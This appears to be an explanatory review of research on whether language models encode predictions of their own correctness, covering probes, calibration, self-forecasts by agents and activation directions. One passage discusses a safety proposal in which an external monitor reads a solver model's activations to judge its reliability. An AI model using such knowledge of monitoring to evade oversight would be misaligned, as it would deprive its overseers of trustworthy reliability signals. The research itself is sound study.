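# Evidence that language models internally encode predictions of their own correctness and behavior

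## What does it mean for a model to encode a prediction about itself?

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every word that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Since about 2022, researchers have reported that they can often use the numbers inside the model to predict whether its answer will be right, after it has processed the question but before it has produced a word. Researchers have also tried to predict what a model is about to do, such as whether it will decline to answer.

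People often summarize these results by saying that models encode predictions about themselves, which can mean several things. A modest reading is that an engineer can extract a forecast of the model's correctness or behavior from its internals. A much stronger one is that the model has a representation of itself. The difference matters to anyone who wants a model to flag its own likely errors, and to anyone who would prefer that a powerful model have no representation of itself.

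### From a question to activations

Take the question "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?" It comes from a set that Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, put to six open models. A model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. In Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, give the rule for one layer, which in words is:

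new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from other tokens, so the vector at "located" can include information from "Hungerford". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token's vector separately and often supplies stored facts. Each layer only adds to the vector, so after layer 20 it equals the starting vector plus the contributions of layers 1 to 20. This running total at a given layer and token is called an activation, or hidden state. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the activation at the last token into a score for each word in the vocabulary, and another function turns those scores into probabilities.

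In these models, each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The last token of the question is therefore the first whose activations can reflect the whole question, and the model computes them before it writes any of the answer. The 4,096 numbers in these activations aren't labeled "topic" or "difficulty", so researchers have to run experiments to find out what information they contain.

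### Probes

The usual experiment uses a probe, which is a small classifier. A researcher freezes the model, runs it on thousands of questions, saves one activation per question, and marks each answer right or wrong. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the mark from the activation. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the method to studies from 2015 that looked for grammar and meaning in word vectors.

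Most probes in this field are linear, which means that they take a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use an especially plain one. They average the activations for questions that the model answered correctly, average those for questions it got wrong, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction, w. To score a new activation h, they measure how far it lies along that direction from the midpoint m between the two averages:

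score = (h − m) · w / |w|

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for correct answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A new question with activation (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, slightly on the correct side, and one with activation (0, 4) scores −2, well on the wrong side. The second number doesn't affect the score because its average was the same for correct and wrong answers in the training questions.

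Simple tools like these are preferable because a large, flexible probe can find patterns in noise or work out the answer itself from crude cues. Its success is then weak evidence about the model. As a check, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real ones. A probe that reaches 80 percent on real labels has found something if it reaches only 52 percent on random ones, but the result is hard to interpret if it reaches 76.

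### Ranking and calibration

We can measure how good a prediction of success is in two ways, and a prediction can do well on one and badly on the other.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a probe gives two correct answers the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and two wrong answers 0.6 and 0.2. Of the four ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, the correct answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

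Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual outcomes. If a model assigns a 70 percent probability to answering each of a hundred questions correctly and gets about 70 of them right, it is well calibrated at that level.

*PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting the scores of language models, points out that rescaling a predictor's confidences without changing their order leaves its AUROC unchanged, so a badly calibrated predictor can still have a high AUROC. For example, if a model assigns 0.99 and 0.98 to its two correct answers and 0.97 and 0.96 to its two wrong ones, its AUROC is 1 because both correct answers rank above both wrong ones, but its average confidence is 97.5 percent when only half its answers are correct. Conversely, a model that gets half its questions right and assigns 0.5 to every answer is calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 (ties count half) and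 its confidences are useless for deciding which answers to trust.

Real cases lie in between. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, rate its confidence in its own answers. Its stated confidence was off by 12 percentage points on average, which they consider reasonable, and the AUROC was 0.71. Sending the ten least certain answers in a batch to a human requires only a good ranking, which AUROC measures, while a rule such as "answer only above 90 percent" also requires calibration. The probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues outputs a distance rather than a probability, so they report only its AUROC.

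### Decodable, used, reportable, self-attributed

If a probe predicts a model's success with a high AUROC, information about that success is at least *decodable*, meaning that someone with the right tool can extract it from the activations. It is a further claim that the information is *used*, meaning that the model would behave differently if the information were different. The information is *reportable* if the model can put it into words when asked, and if those words depend on the internal state they describe. It is *self-attributed* if the model represents it as a fact about itself, a particular system with particular strengths and weaknesses.

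*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) uses a toy example to show that decodable information can go unused. The right answer is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the model's internal state holds it exactly. The model's last step gives option 0 a score of 0, and gives option 1 a score of −2 when the right answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. Option 0 always scores higher, so the model always outputs 0, even though a probe on the internal state would identify the right answer every time.

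A trained model can rank cases well but put the cut-off between them in the wrong place. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that had to judge cases valid or invalid and answered YES every time. The gap between its internal scores for YES and NO was still larger for valid cases than for invalid ones. The gap was shifted too far towards YES across all cases, and correcting a single threshold raised accuracy to 81 percent. The model was judging the cases and not its own success, but a correctness signal could have the same problem.

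To show that a model uses an encoded prediction, a researcher has to alter the prediction and see whether the model's behavior changes. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) added a "high confidence" vector to Gemma's activations, and the model declined fewer questions. Adding the opposite vector made it decline more. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, since a model may hold the same information in several places and use a copy that the intervention didn't alter.

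A model can also use information that it cannot report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that models sometimes misdescribe the internal mechanisms they use to calculate. Similarly, training might teach a model to decline to answer whenever a certain internal signal is low, without connecting that signal to what it says about its certainty. The model would decline at the right moments and still claim to be 90 percent sure of everything. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that internal signals and stated confidence can be separate in this way. It reports that linear probes can recover both accuracy and stated confidence from activations, but the two directions are nearly at right angles, so moving activations along one barely moves them along the other.

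The step from a report to self-attribution is the easiest to skip. Lindsey gives the example of stimulating the internal features that push a model towards the word "love" and asking it what it is thinking about. It may well answer "I am thinking about love". The answer is accurate and the internal state caused it, but the model may only have started a natural sentence and completed it with the word that the stimulation favored. It need not have represented itself as having a thought about love before finishing the sentence. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) goes further, describing a simple hypothetical rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a vector passes a threshold. The rule's reports could be reliable even though nothing in it monitors the state as such.

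These cases lack a second-order representation, meaning a representation of another internal state. Singh and colleagues compare it to the difference between an ordinary program, which uses the values in its memory, and a reflective one, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Lindsey tests for this indirectly by injecting a concept into a model's activations and asking whether the model notices an unexpected thought, a question that the injected word alone cannot answer. He concedes that this does not demonstrate second-order representations directly. Singh and colleagues doubt that it shows even awareness of the injection, because a model might answer yes whenever its state is unusual for any reason. When they pushed four open models towards a concept through the prompt alone, the models frequently reported that their internal states had been tampered with.

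Self-attribution requires a little more. "This answer was a guess" is second-order, but it does not yet describe a system in the world. For that, the model would have to connect the guess with its general knowledge of a particular product that has a name, a developer and a record of errors. A model can also acquire such knowledge without examining itself. Lindsey points out that a model may correctly call itself a transformer-based language model because it learned to in training, without inspecting anything. In the same way, it could learn from published test results that models of its kind are poor at long multiplication. So the later of the four claims do not always depend on the earlier ones, and a model might have the last kind of information about a weakness while its activations on a given question contain no usable sign of a likely error.

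### Privileged access, public and private signal

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) takes the term "privileged access" from the philosophy of mind, where it means a way of knowing one's own current mental states that differs from how others know them. For example, a hungry person feels the hunger, while others have to infer it from clues such as the time of day. A language model has privileged access if it can know something about itself that an outside observer with the same behavioral evidence could not.

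The comparison with an outsider is the most important part of this definition. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) requires the model's route to the information to be more reliable than any route open to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. Without the limit on computation, a third party with a copy of the model and plenty of time could always match it. Song and colleagues tested the idea on "temperature", a setting that makes a model's choice of words more or less random. Models can sometimes tell whether their own temperature is high or low, but they were no better at judging it than at judging the temperature of other models. Any reader can infer the setting from the style of the text, so judging it correctly doesn't require access to the model's internals. The more general test is to train a second model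 on the same data and check whether it predicts the first as well as the first predicts itself.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) treats the activations that probes read as a combination of two parts. The public part holds features of the question that any competent model could supply, such as its subject and the kind of thing it asks about. The private part holds states of the one model under study, such as whether it has retrieved the fact from memory. With the Hungerford question, any model can register that the town is small, and questions about small towns probably go wrong more often than questions about capitals. The private part would include whether this model has a retrievable link from Hungerford to the right country.

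*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction and shows why it is easy to miss. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a probe can predict many of its failures just by detecting history questions. This signal is public even though the weakness is specific to the model, because anyone with the model's past results and the text of the new question could make the same prediction without access to its internals.

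Finding a private signal in a model does not show that the model has privileged access to it. A probe may find a private signal that the model can neither use nor report, in which case the engineer with the probe has better access to it than the model does.

One proposal in AI safety would keep a problem-solving model (the solver) ignorant of itself and have a separate module (the external monitor) judge its reliability. If only a probe can read the solver's signal about its own reliability, the solver encodes that signal but is otherwise ignorant of itself. If the signal already guides the solver's decisions, however, removing it may make the solver perform worse. For public signal, the monitor could be any competent model that reads the question and has the solver's track record, but for private signal it would also need access to the solver's activations.

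## Can a model say whether it knows an answer?

The simplest way to find out whether a model can predict its own success is to ask it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic study that much of the later work builds on, tested four models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Except in one short experiment, these models had been trained only to continue text, not to act as assistants.

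The study measured two probabilities. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability it assigns, before any answer is proposed, to answering a question correctly.

### P(True): judging an answer that already exists

To obtain P(True), the researchers had the model answer a question. They then gave it a new prompt containing the question, the proposed answer and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and recorded the probability it assigned to (A). If a model proposes James Monroe as the third US president and then assigns (A) a probability of 0.2, its P(True) for that answer is 0.2.

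Without worked examples in the prompt, typical P(True) values were close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding examples made calibration much better but improved the ranking less. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, though more for trivia and arithmetic than for code or long math solutions. Self-evaluation mostly improved with model size. When Kadavath and colleagues kept only the answers with a P(True) above 0.5, accuracy rose, and more so for larger models.

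P(True) is a judgment about the world, even though the model wrote the proposed answer. The model has no explicit way to tell its own words from someone else's. The researchers had models of each size judge answers from models of the other sizes. Larger models were better judges, and answers from small models were easier for judges of every size to classify. Ordinary fact-checking would produce the same pattern, so accurate P(True) estimates are weak evidence of self-knowledge.

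### P(IK): predicting success before answering

For P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues added a value head to the model, an extra output that turns the activation at the last token of the question into a number between 0 and 1. The value head resembles a probe, but training adjusted the whole model along with it. Accurate P(IK) predictions therefore show that a model can learn to predict its success, but do not show that its activations contained the prediction before training.

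The labels came from the model's own record. For each trivia question, the researchers sampled 30 answers at temperature 1 and marked each one right or wrong. Suppose 18 of the 30 are correct. The question then enters the training set 30 times, 18 times with the label "I know" and 12 times with the label "I don't know". If the head outputs p, its average loss on these copies is

loss = −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

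The loss is lowest where 0.6/p equals 0.4/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.6. The 30 yes-or-no labels therefore work as a single target of 0.6. With natural logarithms, an output of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.67, and an overconfident 0.9 gives a loss of 0.98.

The target measures how often the model succeeds, but a model can succeed without knowing the answer. The paper credits the researcher Owain Evans with an example. If the task is to name a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picks a number in that range at random will be right about three times in four.

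On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 and was very well calibrated. The smallest models were less well calibrated. The researchers then tested the trivia-trained head on other tasks and compared it with a head trained on trivia, arithmetic, filling in a missing word (LAMBADA) and writing Python functions. Neither head was trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The table also gives the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always predicting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

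| Task | Trained on trivia only (AUROC / Brier) | Trained on four tasks (AUROC / Brier) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Missing word | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| Math word problems | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

Ranking transferred to new tasks better than calibration did. On arithmetic, the trivia-trained head ranked the problems by difficulty almost as well as it could have, but its probabilities did not match how often the model was right, and its Brier score was not far below 0.25, the score for always predicting 0.5. On the missing-word task, it gave almost every question a low probability, so its Brier score was worse than 0.25. It was mostly underconfident on new tasks. Training on four tasks improved calibration on the word problems but made the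 head overconfident on them. Larger models were better than smaller ones at ranking questions from unfamiliar tasks.

### Sources and hints

P(IK) also rose when the prompt included helpful information, although training had used only bare questions. The largest model's P(IK) for "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" was 18 percent. It rose to 78 percent when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. Across many trivia questions, short articles raised P(IK) more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

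For the math problems, Kadavath and colleagues added parts of a worked solution. P(IK) generally rose as they included more of the solution. Faulty solutions produced lower scores than good ones, though they still partly misled the models, and a solution to a different problem lowered the score.

These results suggest that the head did more than memorize which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. They don't show that it used information about the model itself, since anyone can see that an article about Idaho's rodeo hall of fame makes the question easy.

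*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how a model's own reasoning affects its judgment of whether it can solve a problem. It had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, write solutions to math problems, then asked "Can you solve this problem correctly?" after longer and longer stretches of each solution. The model's yes-or-no answers became more decisive as the stretches grew. But the test compared these answers with the model's final yes or no, not with whether the solution was right, so it doesn't show whether the judgments became more accurate.

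### Two models predicting themselves and each other

To test whether P(IK) measures only how hard a question is in general, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training text. They trained each model to predict P(IK) from its own record on trivia questions. They then looked at the test questions that only one model answered correctly, 650 for A and 826 for B.

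Each model's average P(IK) was 5 to 7 percentage points higher on the questions only it got right than on the questions only the other model got right. Model A averaged 0.463 on its own questions and 0.408 on B's, while Model B averaged 0.477 on its own and 0.409 on A's. This difference is specific to the model, but it could still be public signal, since anyone with the same record might have learned to predict it.

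Their second experiment deals with this objection by training both A and B on the same records, first to predict A's successes and then to predict B's. The two models predicted A's successes about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.8633 for A and 0.8631 for B, but B did better on its own successes, scoring 0.8717 to A's 0.8460. They call the results "mixed but encouraging". B may have been slightly better at this kind of prediction in general, and each model may have had a small advantage in predicting itself, so that the two effects canceled on A's successes and added up on B's. But one pair of models isn't enough to distinguish this explanation from chance. Working with larger models, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) later found in *Generalized Correctness Models* that a model generally predicts its own correctness no better than an unrelated model does.

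### What current models forecast

Most recent tests skip the special training and ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which contains a problem, the instruction "Do not solve it at all", and a request for a confidence from 0 to 100 percent. The stated number may leave out information that a probe could read from the activations for the same question, but researchers can collect it without access to the model's internals, so they can test closed commercial models.

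Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, can solve a short problem in their hidden reasoning before they forecast whether they will succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, therefore turned hidden reasoning off when they asked GPT, Claude and Llama models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models showed a trend of improvement.

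The same researchers also tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, paying a dollar for a success and charging a dollar for a failure, and picked tasks so that the model could do about half of them. All the models still forecast success more than half the time after seeing their own failures. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to turn down more contracts and earned more, mostly because they had become more cautious and not because they chose better. The models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, so their poor choices came from forecasts that were too high.

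Researchers can leave reasoning on when they ask an agent to forecast its success, because an agent's task takes many steps with tools and can't be finished in hidden reasoning. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such forecasts on 100 software tasks that typically need changes to several files. Before each attempt, a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run or change it. Gemini 3 Pro forecast a 99 percent chance of success on average but succeeded 22 percent of the time. Forecasts from GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 were less extreme, but their AUROCs were only 0.62 and 0.64, with error ranges that reach down to about 0.5.

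In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to forecast their success on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal. The models were GLM-5.2, a strong open model, and two models of about 9 billion parameters. All three were overconfident, the small ones much more so. On the harder of two test sets, every model lowered its forecasts, but by less than its success rate fell.

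The hardest tasks come from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of settling. After the researchers removed unclear and already solved problems, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 61.7 percent, but it settled only nine of them, or 10.3 percent. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50 percent for every problem. Its forecasts were still useful for ranking the problems, since it settled 4 of the 17 to which it gave 75 percent or more and 5 of the other 70.

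| Test | Model | Success rate | Overestimate (percentage points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues, software | GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 35 | 0.62 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 37 | 0.64 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77 | 0.53 |
| Suvarna and colleagues, terminal (harder set) | GLM-5.2 | 62% | 15 | – |
| | Tmax-9B | 32% | 24 | – |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 22% | 41 | – |
| Khaitan and colleagues, mathematics | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 10% | 51 | 0.71 |

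The average forecasts were all too high. Gemini aside, they lie between about 55 and 77 percent, while the success rates run from 10 to 62 percent, so forecasts vary much less than results do. The gap in mathematics might have been smaller on a random list of problems, because the model picked its own, and a list of problems that look solvable to it will contain many whose chances it overestimated. The AUROC is based on only nine successes, some of which were linked problems solved by a single argument.

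Models' forecasts of their own success often don't improve once work is under way. When Barkan and colleagues asked for a new forecast after every tool call on a set of programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and reasoning models did no better than the others. The agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested usually became less confident during a task, but their confidence fell nearly as much on successful attempts as on failed ones. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that agents' early uncertainty in long searches did not predict failure, but that their stated confidence became much more predictive after their last change of direction.

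### Judging the question instead of oneself

An AUROC above 0.5 shows that a forecast contains information about success, but not where that information came from. It could come from self-inspection or from the difficulty of the question. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) measures difficulty as the share of a reference group of models that get a problem wrong. Difficulty defined this way doesn't depend on which model makes the forecast.

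Question difficulty alone can be enough to predict fairly well which answers a model will get right. Suppose a test has ten easy and ten hard questions, and a model gets nine of the easy ones and two of the hard ones right. A forecaster that gives one high score to every easy question and one low score to every hard question has an AUROC of 0.85, about the same as P(IK) on trivia, without any information about the model. If it overestimates the model, it might assign 98 percent to the easy questions and 70 percent to the hard ones. Its average forecast would then be 84 percent against a success rate of 55 percent, but its AUROC would still be 0.85. Most tests of current models also find fair ranking with forecasts that are too high, though training that rewards a confident tone could produce the same pattern.

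Suvarna and colleagues describe two terminal tasks attempted by GLM-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the first, both models forecast an 88 percent chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Those forecasts seem to be based on the task alone. On the second, GLM-5.2 forecast 96 percent and succeeded 29 times, while Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18 percent and succeeded once, so the forecasts fit the difference between the models.

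Comparing repeated attempts at the same task holds difficulty fixed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), two Qwen2.5 agents without special training worked on simulated household tasks. Their confidence in the first few steps separated tasks that went well from tasks that went badly, with an AUROC of about 0.83 for both agents. Between attempts at the same task, the AUROC was 0.61 for one agent and 0.46 for the other. Part of that drop is unavoidable because two attempts at the same task start out identical and differ little early on. Still, the 0.83 figure measures how well the agents judged the difficulty of tasks, and on its own it could easily be mistaken for a measure of self-knowledge.

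The most direct way to check whether a model's predictions draw on self-knowledge is to compare them with its predictions about AI models in general. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) showed models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, the exact questions of a capability test and asked each to predict its success rate in each subject. The predictions correlated with the real rates at 0.43, compared with 0.40 when the models were asked about "capable AI agents in general". The average measured success of the other models, which can be calculated without asking the model anything, correlated at 0.83. However, the models largely found the same subjects hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 percent of the reliable variation was specific to any one model, so even perfect insight into its own peculiarities would have improved a model's predictions very little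 on that test.

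## Can success be read from activations before the answer begins?

If a probe ranks questions better than a model's stated confidence does, the model encodes more about its chances of answering correctly than that confidence reflects. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared the two on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

### A direction for correctness

They used the simple probe described earlier, which scores an activation by how far it lies along the direction from the average activation for wrong answers to the average for right ones. They recorded each activation at the last token of the question and had the models answer at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token.

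Although a more flexible probe might predict better, the researchers chose this simple one because the model's later layers could plausibly use information that lies along a single direction.

The researchers also had to choose which layer's activations to use, and they set aside 10,000 trivia questions for this. Early layers predicted success poorly. The AUROC rose until about the middle of the network and then leveled off, presumably because a model needs several layers to combine the words of a question and retrieve what it has stored about them. The best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 16 of 32 in Mistral 7B, but 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

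### From trivia to other subjects

The main test was whether a direction learned from one kind of question works on others. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained each model's direction on TriviaQA, a large public set of trivia questions, and tested it on unseen trivia and five other sets. Three are factual, covering the birth years of notable people, the countries that cities belong to, and the winners of Olympic gold medals. The fourth contains plain arithmetic, such as "What is 531 times 955?", and the fifth is GSM8K, the school-level word problems.

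They compared the direction with two baselines, the model's stated confidence as a percentage and a classifier given only an embedding of the question. The embedding is a list of 3,072 numbers that a separate OpenAI model uses to represent the question's meaning. The classifier learned from the same trivia record which questions the model tends to get wrong, but had no access to the model's activations. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, and its last column gives the direction's range over all six models.

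| Test set | Direction | Stated confidence | Question embedding | Direction, all six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.580 | 0.759 | 0.734–0.826 |
| Notable People | 0.708 | 0.594 | 0.583 | 0.680–0.825 |
| Cities | 0.880 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.732–0.880 |
| Medals | 0.770 | 0.665 | 0.568 | 0.586–0.770 |
| Arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.913 | 0.449 | 0.782–0.858 |
| GSM8K | 0.499 | 0.598 | 0.573 | 0.499–0.601 |

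On Notable People and Cities, the direction beat both baselines for every model, by 0.06 to 0.22. The direction and stated confidence differed most in Llama 3.1 8B. Its stated percentages were no better than chance on trivia and all three factual sets, while the direction in its activations scored between 0.68 and 0.80.

In several cases, though, the baselines predicted success better than the direction did. On trivia, the embedding classifier beat the direction for five of the six models. A more flexible version, which combined many small decision trees, beat the direction for all six, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.90. So a classifier can predict a model's trivia results better than this probe without using the model's activations. On arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence was the best predictor, and on Medals the embedding classifier beat the direction for Qwen 2.5 7B.

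The embedding classifiers' advantage didn't carry over to new subjects. On Notable People, the decision trees fell to between 0.52 and 0.62. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had learned quirks of the trivia questions, while the direction captures a real internal signal of competence that the question's wording does not supply. The result supports the claim about the classifiers better than the claim about the direction, because it compares activations with only one embedding. Activations from a different language model might have carried over just as well, and later studies made that comparison.

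Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest, and those about the actors Jim Carter and David Keith scored lowest. The question about A. A. Milne also scored high, but the model answered 1892 instead of 1882. The direction seems to follow how well known a person is, which predicts success for almost any model, so these examples also leave open whether it reflects anything specific to Mistral 7B.

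### What carries over and what does not

A direction that ranks answers well on a new subject may still lack a usable cut-off between likely right and likely wrong. Ministral 8B's direction had an AUROC of 0.840 on Cities, but with the cut-off learned on trivia, it classified answers with 50 percent accuracy, no better than chance. When both the direction and the cut-off were learned from Cities, accuracy was 77 percent.

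The earlier two-number example, with averages of (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones, shows how this can happen. Suppose the average activation on a new subject is (5, 1) for right answers and (3.5, 1) for wrong ones. Measured from the old midpoint of (2, 1), these averages score 3 and 1.5. Right answers still rank higher, but nearly all answers fall on the "correct" side of zero. A monitor that had to accept or reject answers on a new subject would therefore need some marked examples from that subject to reset its cut-off.

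Finding a direction that predicts correctness might not take many examples. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a fairly good one with 160 trivia questions, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set of about 48,500. Larger models needed fewer examples. The researchers take this as evidence that correctness lies along a simple line in the activations. But the method is also part of the reason so few examples were enough, since averaging two groups of activations leaves little room to overfit.

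They also trained a separate direction on each of the other sets and measured the angles between them. The Cities and Notable People directions were somewhat aligned with each other and with the trivia direction, but most other pairs were nearly at right angles. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, so these directions had little in common. A direction learned from medal questions may predict whether medal answers are correct from cues such as the sport or the decade. The researchers acknowledge that some directions captured cues of this kind rather than correctness. The trivia direction carried over best to the other sets, probably because trivia covers so many topics that no single cue works for all of them.

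The wording of the prompts may explain part of the disagreement, because each set had its own instructions and worked examples. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) used the same averaging method to build directions for whether a model is being evaluated. Directions from two framings of the same concept were much less aligned than directions from two halves of the data under one framing. A direction built to carry no information about evaluation still recovered much of the published scores. Correctness directions may not have the same weakness to the same degree, but an experiment that varied the prompt and kept the questions fixed would measure it.

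### Why did the trivia direction fail on word problems?

On GSM8K, the trivia direction was close to chance for every model, and adding more trivia to the training data didn't help. Directions trained on GSM8K itself classified 65 to 67 percent of cases correctly, against 50 percent for the trivia direction. Activations at the end of a word problem therefore contain information about success, but along a different direction from the one learned on trivia.

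The choice of layer explains some of the failure. In Llama 3.3 70B, switching from layer 76, the best layer for trivia, to layer 32 raised the AUROC from 0.499 to 0.625 on GSM8K and from 0.835 to 0.979 on arithmetic. Choosing the layer after seeing the test results inflates these figures, but even so, no model scored above 0.68 on GSM8K.

The models also had to answer without writing out their steps, because the prompt's examples gave only a final number. They got only 11 to 44 percent of the word problems right. Llama 3.3 70B would solve far more of them if it could write out the steps. The experiment therefore shows that a signal about recalling facts doesn't predict success at multi-step calculation without written steps. It didn't test the way people normally use these models for mathematics, which is to let them write the steps out.

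In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B write step-by-step solutions to math problems, and trained a small neural network to predict success from the activation at the end of the prompt. Half the solutions in each set were correct, so guessing would score 50 percent. For Llama, the predictions were right 76.4 percent of the time on olympiad problems, 69.1 percent on Chinese school problems and 60 percent on algebra questions.

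As a control, they trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to make the same predictions from the text alone. It reached 69.1, 66.2 and 53.5 percent on the three sets. For Mistral, the lead over BERT was only 2 to 5 points. With 1,000 test problems per set, the smallest of these leads could be due to chance. BERT also handles mathematical text poorly, so a better text-only model might close the gap without using Llama's activations.

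The first forecast was sometimes as accurate as any later one. On the olympiad problems, a probe that read Llama's activations at the end of the solution predicted correctness with 75.9 percent accuracy, slightly lower than before the solution began. On the algebra questions, accuracy rose from 60 to 69.4 percent, so the written steps added information there.

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues trained linear probes on one set of mathematics problems and tested them on others. For six of seven model settings, a probe trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73 on GSM8K. For the seventh, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, the AUROC was only 0.515. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got 0.50 to 0.60 with probes trained on trivia, which suggests that success signals carry over within mathematics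 more easily than from facts to mathematics. But the comparison is loose, because the 2026 study let models write out their working and used a more heavily tuned probe.

### Human difficulty and the model's own difficulty

A math problem can be hard for people, for a particular model, or for both. To find out which kind of difficulty these probes detect, Lugoloobi and colleagues separated the two using records of student and model performance on about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC).

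They measured how hard problems are for humans with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates a problem's difficulty based on which students solved it. They measured difficulty for the model by its share of correct answers over repeated attempts, as Kadavath and colleagues did for P(IK).

The small Qwen models made 50 attempts per problem. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with low, medium and high settings for how long it reasons, made 5. The researchers trained one linear probe for each measure. They scored the predictions by Spearman correlation, which compares two rank orders and is 1 when they match and 0 when they are unrelated. A baseline predicted the same measures from the words in the problem.

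| Predicted quantity | Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS, low | GPT-OSS, medium | GPT-OSS, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty | Probe | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| | Words only | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Own success rate | Probe | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| | Words only | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

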